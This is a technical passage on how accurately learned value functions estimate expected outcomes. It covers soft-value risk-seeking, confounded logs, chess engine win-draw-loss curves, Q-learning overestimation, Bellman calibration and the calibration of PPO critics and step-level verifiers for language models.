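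A network can also learn V* with ordinary squared error if the label is changed. Zhang suggests training the network to predict exp((r − M)/β), where M is the highest possible reward, then taking the logarithm of its output, multiplying by β and adding M. The network learns the mean of this transformed reward. With the same loss and r as the label, it would learn the average reward.

The trained policy also contains information about these values. At the optimum, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r − V*. For the good answer with β equal to 1, both sides are about 2.3. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes using such log-ratios to score the individual steps of language-model agents. But the log-ratios give only differences between values, and Zhang notes that real training may not reach the exact optimum where the equality holds.

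### When chance goes under the logarithm

The logarithm should be applied only to choices that the policy can change. Suppose the 10 comes from a lottery ticket that wins one time in ten, and the system's only option is to hold the ticket. No policy can make it win more often, so the ticket's value is 1. Applying the formula to the ticket's results would still give 7.7.

Zhang gives an even simpler case. A single forced action leads to a reward of 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss, so every policy is worth 0.5. With chance under the logarithm, the result is 0.62 when β is 1, and 0.93 when β is 0.1. The correct calculation averages over chance first and applies the logarithm only to the choice of action. When the only reward comes at the end,

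Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β·log Σ π_ref(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where the sum runs over the available actions.

One well-known approach to reinforcement learning treats choosing actions as inferring what someone would have done, given that everything went well. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that exact inference computes a value by averaging the exponentials of future values over chance events and then taking the logarithm, instead of averaging the values themselves. One very good possible result then dominates the value, even if disaster is likely, and the system takes extreme risks. This happens because the inference also revises the probabilities of chance events, as if the system could control which ones occur. Levine fixes this by keeping those probabilities unchanged.

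Ranking lotteries by β·log E[exp(r/β)] gives the same order as ranking them by E[exp(r/β)]. The latter is an expected utility, so a system that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But its utility function makes it risk-seeking with respect to r, which the designer who chose r did not specify.

The distinction rarely matters for a chatbot that only writes text, because the next state is the text so far plus the word the chatbot chose, with no outside randomness. It does matter for an agent that searches the web or runs programs, because the agent can't choose what comes back.

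### Other changes to the critic or the reward

In implicit Q-learning, Kostrikov and colleagues estimate the value of a state from a fixed record of someone else's actions. They value each action by its average return over chance outcomes, then take an upper expectile of those values across the recorded actions. Suppose half of the recorded actions earned a certain 2 and half were gambles with a one-in-ten chance of 10. The action values are 2 and 1, and their 0.9 expectile is 1.9, which is the expected return of a policy that takes the certain 2 nine times in ten. If we took the expectile over the raw returns instead, lucky gambles would raise it to 3.9, more than either action earns on average. The method's state value is therefore the expected return of a better policy than the recorded one, though not necessarily of the policy that the method finally produces.

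Other critics are designed to give low estimates. Some methods that learn from recorded data lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data, because an error in those estimates could make a bad action look attractive. A common safeguard, which Kostrikov and colleagues also use, is to train two critics and take the lower estimate. If the true value is 5 and each critic independently outputs 4 or 6 with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 4.5. A low estimate from such a critic may mean that the action is bad, or only that there is little evidence about it.

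Levine points out that a discount factor of 0.9 gives exactly the same values as a 10% chance, at every step, that no more rewards arrive. If rewards really do stop at that rate, for example because customers leave, the discounted value is the expected total reward. Otherwise it describes a world where rewards are more likely to stop than they really are. In Murphy's example of three squares in a row, moving the right way always leads to a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the squares are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, although success is certain from all three.

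Engineers sometimes clip rewards, for example to the range from −1 to 1, so that one learning rate suits many tasks. This turns a 10% chance of a reward of 10 into a 10% chance of a reward of 1, lowering the mean from 1 to 0.1. A certain reward of 0.5 is unaffected. A critic that correctly estimates the expected clipped reward therefore assigns a higher value to the certain 0.5, even though the 10% chance of 10 had twice the expected reward before clipping.

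The extra rewards for promising positions in the previous section are an example of potential-based shaping, which adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is the designer's rating of a state. This lowers each state's value by its rating, which leaves the best action unchanged but can change how states rank against each other. For example, if two positions have win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and ratings of 0.3 and 0.1, their shaped values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the position less likely to win has the higher value. Anyone who knows the ratings can add them back to recover the original values.

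Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns as well as their average. Such a critic could record that the gamble yields 10 one time in ten, and a designer could then compute the expectation of any utility of the return. However, most statistics, unlike the mean, can't be passed back exactly from one state to the one before it. Suppose a state leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y otherwise, that Y always returns 10, and that X has a median return of 0. If X always returns 0, the earlier state's median is 0. If X instead returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, its median is still 0, but the earlier state returns 10 with probability 0.64, so its median is 10. The medians of X and Y therefore don't determine the earlier state's median. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that, because of this problem, the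 statistics such methods learn can differ from the true ones even when each state has its own entry in a table.

### What accompanies an action and what it causes

A network can learn exactly the right mean from a record and still give bad advice. Suppose a hospital's records show which patients received a drug and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was. Doctors gave the drug mostly to the severely ill. The full facts, including the missing column, are these:

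| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 90 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Mildly ill | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All patients | 45 of 100 (45%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The drug helps both groups. But a network trained only on the treatment and the result learns the bottom row, so it assigns 0.45 to the drug and 0.74 to no drug. Statisticians call this confounding. Severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, so the drug is associated with poor results that it doesn't cause.

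Both numbers are perfectly calibrated as predictions about the record, in which 45% of treated patients and 74% of untreated patients recovered. The average over all 200 patients, 59.5%, is also a correct value for the policy that the doctors followed. The error appears only when someone uses the two numbers to choose a treatment. A system that picks the treatment with the higher number will never give the drug and will predict a recovery rate of 74%. With equal numbers of severe and mild cases, the actual rate will be 50%, which is worse than the doctors achieved. Giving everyone the drug would have led to 65%.

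A larger record doesn't help, because it would only confirm the 0.45 more precisely. Caution about unfamiliar actions doesn't help either, since the record contains many examples of both actions. Murphy notes that Q-learning can use logs from existing systems, but the guarantee that it finds the right values assumes that the state includes everything that matters for what happens next. Jeffrey's formula leads to the same bad choice if we take its probabilities from the record, where the chance of recovery given the drug is 0.45. A doctor who has examined the patient knows the severity, and if the probabilities are also conditional on severity, the formula gives the drug the higher value.

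The simplest remedy is to record how ill each patient is. The network then learns values of 0.4 with the drug and 0.2 without it for severe cases, and 0.9 and 0.8 for mild ones. If nobody recorded severity, the hospital can assign the drug at random for a while, so that treated and untreated patients are equally ill on average. A system that learns from its own actions has similar protection, because it can't give the drug more often to severely ill patients if it can't tell who they are. The danger is greatest when the people who chose the logged actions knew something the log leaves out.

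## How accurate learned value functions are

A network trained to predict the mean outcome may still produce estimates that are far from it. Accuracy is relatively easy to check in board games, because the rules are exact, the result is undisputed, and developers can have a program play itself as often as they like and compare its evaluations with how the games turned out.

### Chess engines

Chess programs traditionally gave their evaluations in pawns, with +1 meaning an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Equal differences on this scale don't matter equally. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the Leela Chess Zero engine project, points out that a player can usually hold a draw when one pawn worse but mostly loses when two pawns worse, while the difference between ten and eleven pawns is irrelevant. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo add that developers may transform an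 engine's scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order, so a pawn score may be only a ranking.

Newer engines tie the scale to results. According to the documentation of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing and an almost certain draw. The developers fit these chances to games that Stockfish plays against itself. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists the constants for a version from September 2026. With most of the pieces still on the board, they make the chance of winning from an evaluation of x about 1/(1 + exp((1 − x)/0.2)). The chance of losing follows from the same formula with −x in place of x, and the rest are draws:

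| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Expected score (draw = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.54 |
| +1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.00 |

The expected score is an expected utility for a player who values a draw at half a win, but the evaluation in pawns is not, even though each can be calculated from the other. Suppose evaluations of −1, +1 and +4 correspond to expected scores of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. One opening certainly leads to +1, and another is equally likely to lead to −1, if the opponent finds the right reply, or +4, if the opponent blunders. The second opening has a higher average evaluation, +1.5, but a lower expected score, (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 compared with 0.75.

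An expected score also doesn't show how likely a draw is. DeepMind's AlphaZero and the early Leela networks predicted only the expected score, so they gave 0.5, which an engine displays as zero, both to a certain draw and to a position with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In one championship game, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. The game was drawn, but a single result doesn't show which engine was right.

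When an engine estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, a player can apply her own utilities to them. Leela has a setting for must-win games that counts a draw as a loss, as the noughts-and-crosses program did. LCZero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that an earlier version of this setting worked less well than its developers had hoped, partly because it had little effect on which openings the engine chose.

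These chances also depend on who is playing. Recent Leela networks gave the starting position a 58% chance of a draw at their default settings, and users of the 2023 release can adjust such figures to the players' ratings. Stockfish's figures are for games between two equally strong copies of itself at a fixed, fast time limit. According to its documentation, a player may win even from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak.

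A forum post, *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, distinguishes two meanings of a 50% chance of winning. It could be how often the engine would win if it played on from a particular position many times, or how often it wins from positions that share certain features, such as an evaluation of +1. Stockfish's curve gives the second, so it can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about particular positions.

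### The bias from taking a maximum

Q-learning's target uses the next action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to have a positive error. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. That average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

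The bias then spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to this state gets a target that is 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 too high. If there are ten such actions with errors of the same size, the best of them looks 1.39 + 1.54 = 2.93 better than it is, and the target one step earlier is 0.9 × 2.93, or about 2.6, too high. If the errors never shrank, the excess in the targets would approach 13.9. In practice, more data reduces the errors, and the bias falls in proportion. The bias is also small when one action is clearly the best, because noise then rarely changes which action has the highest estimate.

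In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a remedy for overestimation. The learner keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors, picks the best action according to one set, and takes that action's value from the other. If ten actions are equally good, the resulting estimate is right on average. Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver later found that a well-known deep Q-learning system for Atari games greatly overestimated its future rewards in some games, and that double Q-learning reduced the overestimates.

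Double Q-learning, which is meant to correct overestimation, can make estimates too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. The higher of two estimates averages 1.20. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with a second. It picks the better action 76% of the time, so its estimate averages 0.76, which is slightly further from the true maximum of 1. But 0.76 is the correct expected value for a learner that chooses actions with the first set of estimates and sometimes picks the worse one, while 1.20 is more than either action is worth. Many later methods take the lower of two critics' estimates, which pushes the values down further.

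### Small Bellman errors can hide large value errors

The true values are usually unknown, so engineers often check whether a critic's values agree with each other. The Bellman error is the difference between the critic's value for a state and the average target for that state, where the target is the next reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state. The values are correct if this error is zero for every state, at least when the discount factor is below 1, but they may still be badly wrong if the error is small.

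Small Bellman errors can add up to a large error in value. Suppose a program always loses after 100 moves, and a critic rates the opening at 1 and each later position 0.01 lower than the one before, reaching 0 at the end. No Bellman error is larger than 0.01, but the opening's value is wrong by 1, the largest possible error for a chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every value is too high by 10, each target is too high by 9.9, so the Bellman error is only 0.1. In general, for a discount factor γ, the value error can be as large as the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ.

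Missing data can also make learned values inaccurate. If the data include a step from one state to another but not what happened afterwards, a critic can give both states a value of 0.9, or both 0.1, and have no Bellman error on that step either way. Finding out which value is right requires observing the eventual outcome.

### Critics for language models

With a language model, it is easy to compare learned values with true ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a critic that rates every partial answer. For mathematics problems, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the true value of a half-written solution is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate this chance by giving the model the same half-written text many times and counting how often it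 finishes correctly. PPO's critic doesn't have the bias described above, because its targets are based on the policy's own choices and don't involve taking a maximum.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a seven-billion-parameter model they were training on competition mathematics. To get reference values, they had the model finish each partial solution 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. Few of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference early in training, and the share never rose above 65% later. When they instead averaged the results of nine new continuations, 70% to 90% of the estimates were that close.

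The task is harder than those percentages suggest. If the true chance is 0.5, an average of nine results can't fall within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Averaging nine continuations can be this accurate only if most partial solutions are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success. A critic would be most useful at the steps that do change it.

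To test the critic more directly, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it rated the best one highest. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that the critic had memorised how solutions to the training problems begin, which helps less with later steps because those vary more.

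Yet the same critics scored well on a standard measure, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that a critic's predictions account for. A critic can score this high without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose the model solves one problem 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the critic rates every step 0.95 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The total variance of the results is 0.25 and the variance within each problem is 0.0475, so the explained variance is 0.81.

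PPO can still improve a model with such a critic, because it mainly uses the critic's value as a baseline to subtract from the reward. But better values sped up training when Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average reward of nine sampled continuations. The seven-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and a smaller model did so in a third of the time, even though the extra sampling slowed each round of training.

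*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare critics with simpler methods. The first test used about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 partial solutions, with each reference value estimated from 20 continuations. The simplest method, a group average, gives every partial solution to a problem the same value, which is the share of 40 attempts at that problem that succeeded. Its mean absolute error was 0.164. On data it had not seen, the critic's error was 0.161 in its better setting and 0.169 in the other. On its training data, the critic's error in the better setting was 0.152. Most of the critic's estimates were almost identical to the group average.

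With only 20 continuations, a reference value has a standard error of up to 0.11. Even a perfect critic would have a measured error, averaging about 0.09 for partial solutions with a true chance of success of 0.5, so 0.161 overstates the critic's true error. The comparison with the group average is more reliable because both methods are scored against the same noisy references, and a gap of 0.003 is too small to be of practical use. The benchmark is also harsher on critics than explained variance is. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, so a critic gets less credit for telling easy problems from hard ones.

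In a second test, with a larger model, Chen and colleagues compared more methods across several subjects. The critic was again tested on its own training data, which favours it. Their own method, Hista, averages the final rewards of other attempts at the same problem, giving more weight to attempts in which the model's internal activations are similar. The mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
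|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, on its training data | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| One continuation | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.083 |

The critic, which is about as large as the model, was less accurate than an estimate made by having the model finish each partial solution twice. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, Numca, which averages over attempts that have produced the same numbers so far. Numca reduced the error on problems whose solutions contain many intermediate numbers, but not on science questions.

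In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's value rises and falls with a solution's chance of success. They estimated that chance at nine points in each solution, using 128 continuations from each point, and checked whether the value and the estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. For the PPO critic, they did so 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% of the time at the end. In one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only answer, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

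Noise in the reference values makes these percentages somewhat too low. Wang and colleagues excluded intervals where the two reference values were equal, about half of them by the end, but many of the remaining changes were so small that chance could have determined their direction. When they kept only changes larger than one standard error and trained a standard critic on a fixed model, the critic was still right only 51% of the time. So neither the noise nor the difficulty of keeping up with a changing policy fully explains the low accuracy.

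Their alternative, TPPO, builds the value out of changes. Suppose a half-written solution has an even chance of success, and that the next word appears in 30% of the continuations that succeed and 10% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the word multiplies the odds of success by three, from 1:1 to 3:1, so the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In general,

log-odds of V(s′) = log-odds of V(s) + log[P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)]

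where a is the word that takes the text from s to s′. The TPPO critic outputs one number for each word, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the same final results as an ordinary critic. The formula holds for the true chances of success, but training doesn't guarantee that the critic's numbers match the true log-ratios.

With the model held fixed, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The improvement is real but small, and a critic that is right 54% of the time is still a poor guide to whether a particular step helped.

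The effect on training was much larger. On seven mathematics benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with TPPO and 37.5% with PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better tracking of values, and report that the reward minus the critic's value had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO. But every task had a reward of 0 or 1, so any value between 0 and 1 gives the correct sign whenever the reference differs from the reward. TPPO's values always lie in that range, while an ordinary critic's may not, so part of the gain may come from keeping the values within bounds. The experiments covered models with up to nine billion parameters.

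### Calibration and refinement

A critic can fail because its numbers are systematically too high or too low, or because it gives the same number to situations that differ. Engineers can correct the first fault afterwards, but not the second. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for systems with discounted rewards. They call a value function v Bellman calibrated if

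v(S) = E[R + γ·v(S′) | v(S)]

where S is the present state, R the next reward and S′ the next state under the policy in question. The Bellman equation requires each state's value to equal its average target. Bellman calibration requires this only on average across all the states that share a value, so errors within such a group may cancel out.

Suppose half of a shop's customers spend £2 every month, the other half spend nothing, and nobody ever changes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the true values are £20 and £0. A critic that rates every customer at £10 is Bellman calibrated, because customers spend £1 a month on average, so the average target is £1 + 0.9 × £10 = £10. Yet every value is wrong by £10, and the shop can't use the critic to tell which customers spend money.

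Another critic assigns a value of £12 to the spenders and £2 to the others. These values separate the two groups perfectly, but neither matches its target, which is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 for the spenders and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the others.

van der Laan and Kallus prove that

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

All three errors are root mean squares over the states in the data. The calibration error measures how far the values are from the average targets of their groups. The refinement error is the error left after replacing each of the critic's outputs with the best possible number for the states that receive it. C measures how far the mix of states drifts from the data as the policy runs, and equals 1 if the mix stays the same, as it does in the shop.

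The critic that rates everyone at £10 has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 10. The bound is 100, far above the actual error of 10. The second critic has a refinement error of 0 and a calibration error of about 0.58. Its bound is 5.8, which equals the actual error, so a Bellman error of about £0.58 has produced a value error ten times as large.

The repair procedure works with the second critic. It groups states by their original value, replaces each group's value with the group's average target, and repeats this with the new values. The spenders' value rises from 12 to 12.8, then 13.52, and approaches 20, while the others' value falls from 2 to 1.8, then 1.62, and approaches 0. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 22 rounds less than a tenth of the original error is left. With the first critic, the procedure returns 10 every time, because it puts all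 the customers in one group.

Real values rarely repeat exactly, so van der Laan and Kallus either sort similar values into bins or fit a curve that never falls as the original value rises. If the data come from a different policy, they also reweight the records. For example, if the shop used to send a voucher half the time and now wants the value of always sending one, records with a voucher count twice and the rest are dropped. They combine these weights with a model that predicts the target for each state and action, and the average targets are right if either the weights or the model is correct. This method doesn't solve the problem with the hospital records in the previous section, which left out something that the doctors' choices depended on.

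The distinction helps explain the results for language models. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, rating every partial solution at 0.4 is calibrated, since 40% of attempts with that rating succeed. The rating reflects how hard the problem is but not which steps are good. On new data, the critic in Chen and colleagues' benchmark was hardly more accurate than this kind of rating, and most of its estimates were close to it, so its main fault there was probably poor refinement.

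Mean absolute error can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the two faults. As the previous section showed, it is also minimised by predicting the median rather than the mean, so a miscalibrated value function can have a lower error than a calibrated one. If 70% of the partial solutions to a problem have a 0.1 chance of success and the rest have a 0.9 chance, rating them all at 0.1 gives an error of 0.24, while rating them all at their average of 0.34 gives an error of 0.336.

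Kazemnejad and colleagues report that PPO's critic often rates bad partial solutions as good and good ones as bad, and they call its predictions biased. Poor refinement, meaning a limited ability to tell good partial solutions from bad ones, could produce this pattern by itself. A critic that gives every partial solution the average rating overrates the hopeless ones and underrates the nearly finished ones, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Testing calibration would require grouping partial solutions by the critic's rating instead of their true value, and comparing each rating with the average result for that group.

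If poor refinement is the main fault, recalibrating the critic won't help much, because a correction that depends only on the rating gives two steps with the same rating the same new rating, even if one of them ruins the solution. Hista distinguishes the steps by comparing them with other attempts. Fresh continuations from each step also distinguish them, by showing how each one turns out.

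## Whether step-by-step verifiers give success probabilities

Sampling continuations for every step is slow, so developers can instead sample them in advance and train a process reward model to predict the results. Such a verifier rates each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and people often read a rating of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the solution will reach the right answer. Whether this reading is correct depends first on the training labels.

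### Correct steps and promising steps

Hunter Lightman and colleagues had human annotators label the steps of mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. A verifier trained on such labels estimates the chance that a step is correct. Because skilled annotators are expensive, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a language model called the completer. The completer finishes a solution several times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Each attempt is called a rollout. The step's label is either the fraction of rollouts that reach the known answer or whether any of them does.

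A correct step does not always make a correct final answer likely. On a problem that the completer almost never solves, a correct first step might lead to the right answer 2% of the time. On another problem, a step with an arithmetic error might lead to the right answer 60% of the time, because the completer often corrects the error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore distinguish verifiers, which assess whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success. They argue that training a verifier on rollouts turns it into a value model.

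Learning whether steps are correct also requires different data from learning the chance of success. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) notes that, according to Lightman's group, training a verifier of correctness requires only the location of the first wrong step. A binary search can find that step in a 16-step solution with about four checks. The chance of success can rise and fall many times during a solution, so learning it requires estimates throughout.

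Zhang and colleagues trained three verifiers from the same seven-billion-parameter model, each on a different kind of label. They tested how often each verifier picked a correct answer from eight candidates, and how well it located the first wrong step in a solution. The score for locating errors runs from 0 to 100, and false alarms also lower it.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answer picked | Locating the first error |
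|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels, though fewer, were far better for locating errors. The differences in picking answers are too small to mean much. Taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than all three verifiers, at 66.2%.

The best way to combine the ratings of a solution's steps also depended on the labels. If four steps each have a 0.9 chance of being correct given that the earlier ones are, the whole solution has a 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 chance of being correct. But if each rating is the chance that the whole solution will succeed, multiplying them makes no sense, because each already accounts for the remaining steps. If the ratings are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, their product is 0.125, even though the solution has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that the last rating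 worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while products and minimums worked better for those trained on other labels.

### Labelling a step good if any rollout succeeds

Peiyi Wang and colleagues describe two ways to turn rollouts into a label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained their verifier on hard labels from eight rollouts per step, mainly because this suited their existing training software.

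If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the average hard label is 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

| True chance of success | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard label | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.996 |

The usual classifier loss trains a verifier to predict the average label, so a perfectly trained verifier rates a step with a 0.2 chance of success at 0.83. We could try to calculate the chance from the rating, but ratings between 0.99 and 1 correspond to chances anywhere from 0.44 to 1, so a tiny error in a rating near 1 can become a large error in the chance. The calculation also fails if the verifier gives the same rating to steps with different chances. Suppose half of the steps with the same rating have no chance of success and half have a chance of 0.4. Their average chance is 0.2, but their average label is 0.49, from which we would calculate a chance of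 0.08.

More rollouts make hard labels less like probabilities. With 64 rollouts, a step with a 0.05 chance of success gets an average label of 0.96. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps, the labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the additional rollouts produce false positives.

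Still, the rule is sensible for finding wrong steps. In a hard problem, only one of eight rollouts from a correct step may succeed, and a stricter rule would label that step wrong. When Zhang and colleagues required more successes, performance got worse at both finding errors and picking answers. They also found that hard labels worked better than soft ones after they removed examples where the rollouts and an AI judge disagreed about the location of the error. Developers who choose labels by these tests therefore have a reason to prefer labels that are poor estimates of the probability of success.

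A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, so its expected value is p, the completer's chance of success, for any number of rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a verifier trained on these shares directly, without rounding them to 0 or 1. Its training objective therefore targets the probability that this particular completer succeeds.

### The model that finishes the solution

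Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution as

p = P(the model eventually gives a correct answer | question, steps so far)

The probability that a model will correctly finish a partial solution is the value of that partial solution under the model's policy, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so it depends on the model. Suppose a strong model would finish a given half-written solution correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A verifier that receives only the question and the steps must give the solution the same rating for both models. A rating of 0.6 would be right on average if both models used the verifier equally often, but it would be off by 0.3 for each model.

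The size of this problem is easiest to see before a model has written anything. In the study by Park and colleagues, the smallest model solved 23% of a set of competition problems on the first attempt and the best solved 80%, so no single set of ratings for the problems alone can match both success rates on average.

They tested Math-Shepherd, ReasonEval and, as the main verifier, the one from Alibaba's Qwen team that Zhang and colleagues built with hard labels and an AI judge. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and to 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model then made eight new attempts from every step of each solution. They used the share of these attempts that succeeded as the reference for the verifier's rating of that step.

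The Brier score is the average squared difference between rating and reference. With eight attempts, even a perfect verifier would score up to 0.03 because of noise in the references. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean rating and mean success rate across groups of similar ratings, weighted by group size.

To correct the ratings, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of the verifier on rollouts from 500 other MATH problems. They used quantile regression, which estimates chosen points in the range of plausible success probabilities. For the 10% point, an estimate that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so training pushes the estimate down until only about a tenth of the true values lie below it. The verifier learned the 10%, 50% and 90% points. These are the results for the Qwen verifier before and after the correction,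 using the 50% point:

| Model finishing the solution | MATH500, Brier score | MATH500, calibration error | AIME, Brier score | AIME, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
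| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The original ratings were mostly too high. On AIME, overestimates accounted for at least 96% of the squared error for every model. We would expect this from a verifier that rates whether steps are correct, since an attempt at a hard problem can have many correct steps and still have little chance of success.

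The corrected figures for AIME overstate how well calibrated the verifiers are. Llama-3.2-1B solves about 0.4% of these problems, so a verifier that rated everything at 0 would also have a tiny error. The few high ratings that remained after correction were often still wrong. When Park and colleagues gave every group of ratings equal weight, the corrected calibration error on AIME was between 0.13 and 0.40.

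Simpler corrections use only the rating, and they worked much less well on AIME than fine-tuning, which can also use the text of the problem. But the corrected rating from fine-tuning is a median (the 50% point) rather than a mean, so even a perfect version would not always be the probability a decision-maker needs.

### Separating two sources of error

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a verifier's error into two parts:

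rating − p₂ = (rating − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂)

p₁ is the chance of success for the model that produced the training labels, and p₂ is the chance for the model that now uses the verifier. If the rating is 0.8, p₁ is 0.75 and p₂ is 0.4, the change of model adds 0.35 to the verifier's own error of 0.05, and better training can remove only the 0.05.

One verifier, for problems that combine text and images, was trained on success rates rather than hard labels. On new problems of a familiar kind, with labels from the same source, its errors centred on zero. When a weaker model with two billion parameters finished the solutions, the verifier's ratings were too high on average, even for a familiar kind of problem. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the idea that changing the model that finishes the solutions is enough to cause overestimation.

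The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, gives the verifier 20 separate outputs. A small network weights each output by how well it is likely to predict success on the given solution. To favour low ratings, the method then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the output's rating. If the network weights outputs of 0.5 and 0.6 equally, they combine to 0.51 instead of 0.55.

Qiao and colleagues measure overestimation with the positive Brier score, which Park and colleagues also report. It averages the squared amount by which each rating exceeds the reference, counting ratings at or below the reference as 0. If two solutions each succeed half the time and are rated 0.8 and 0.2, the Brier score is 0.09 but the positive Brier score is 0.045.

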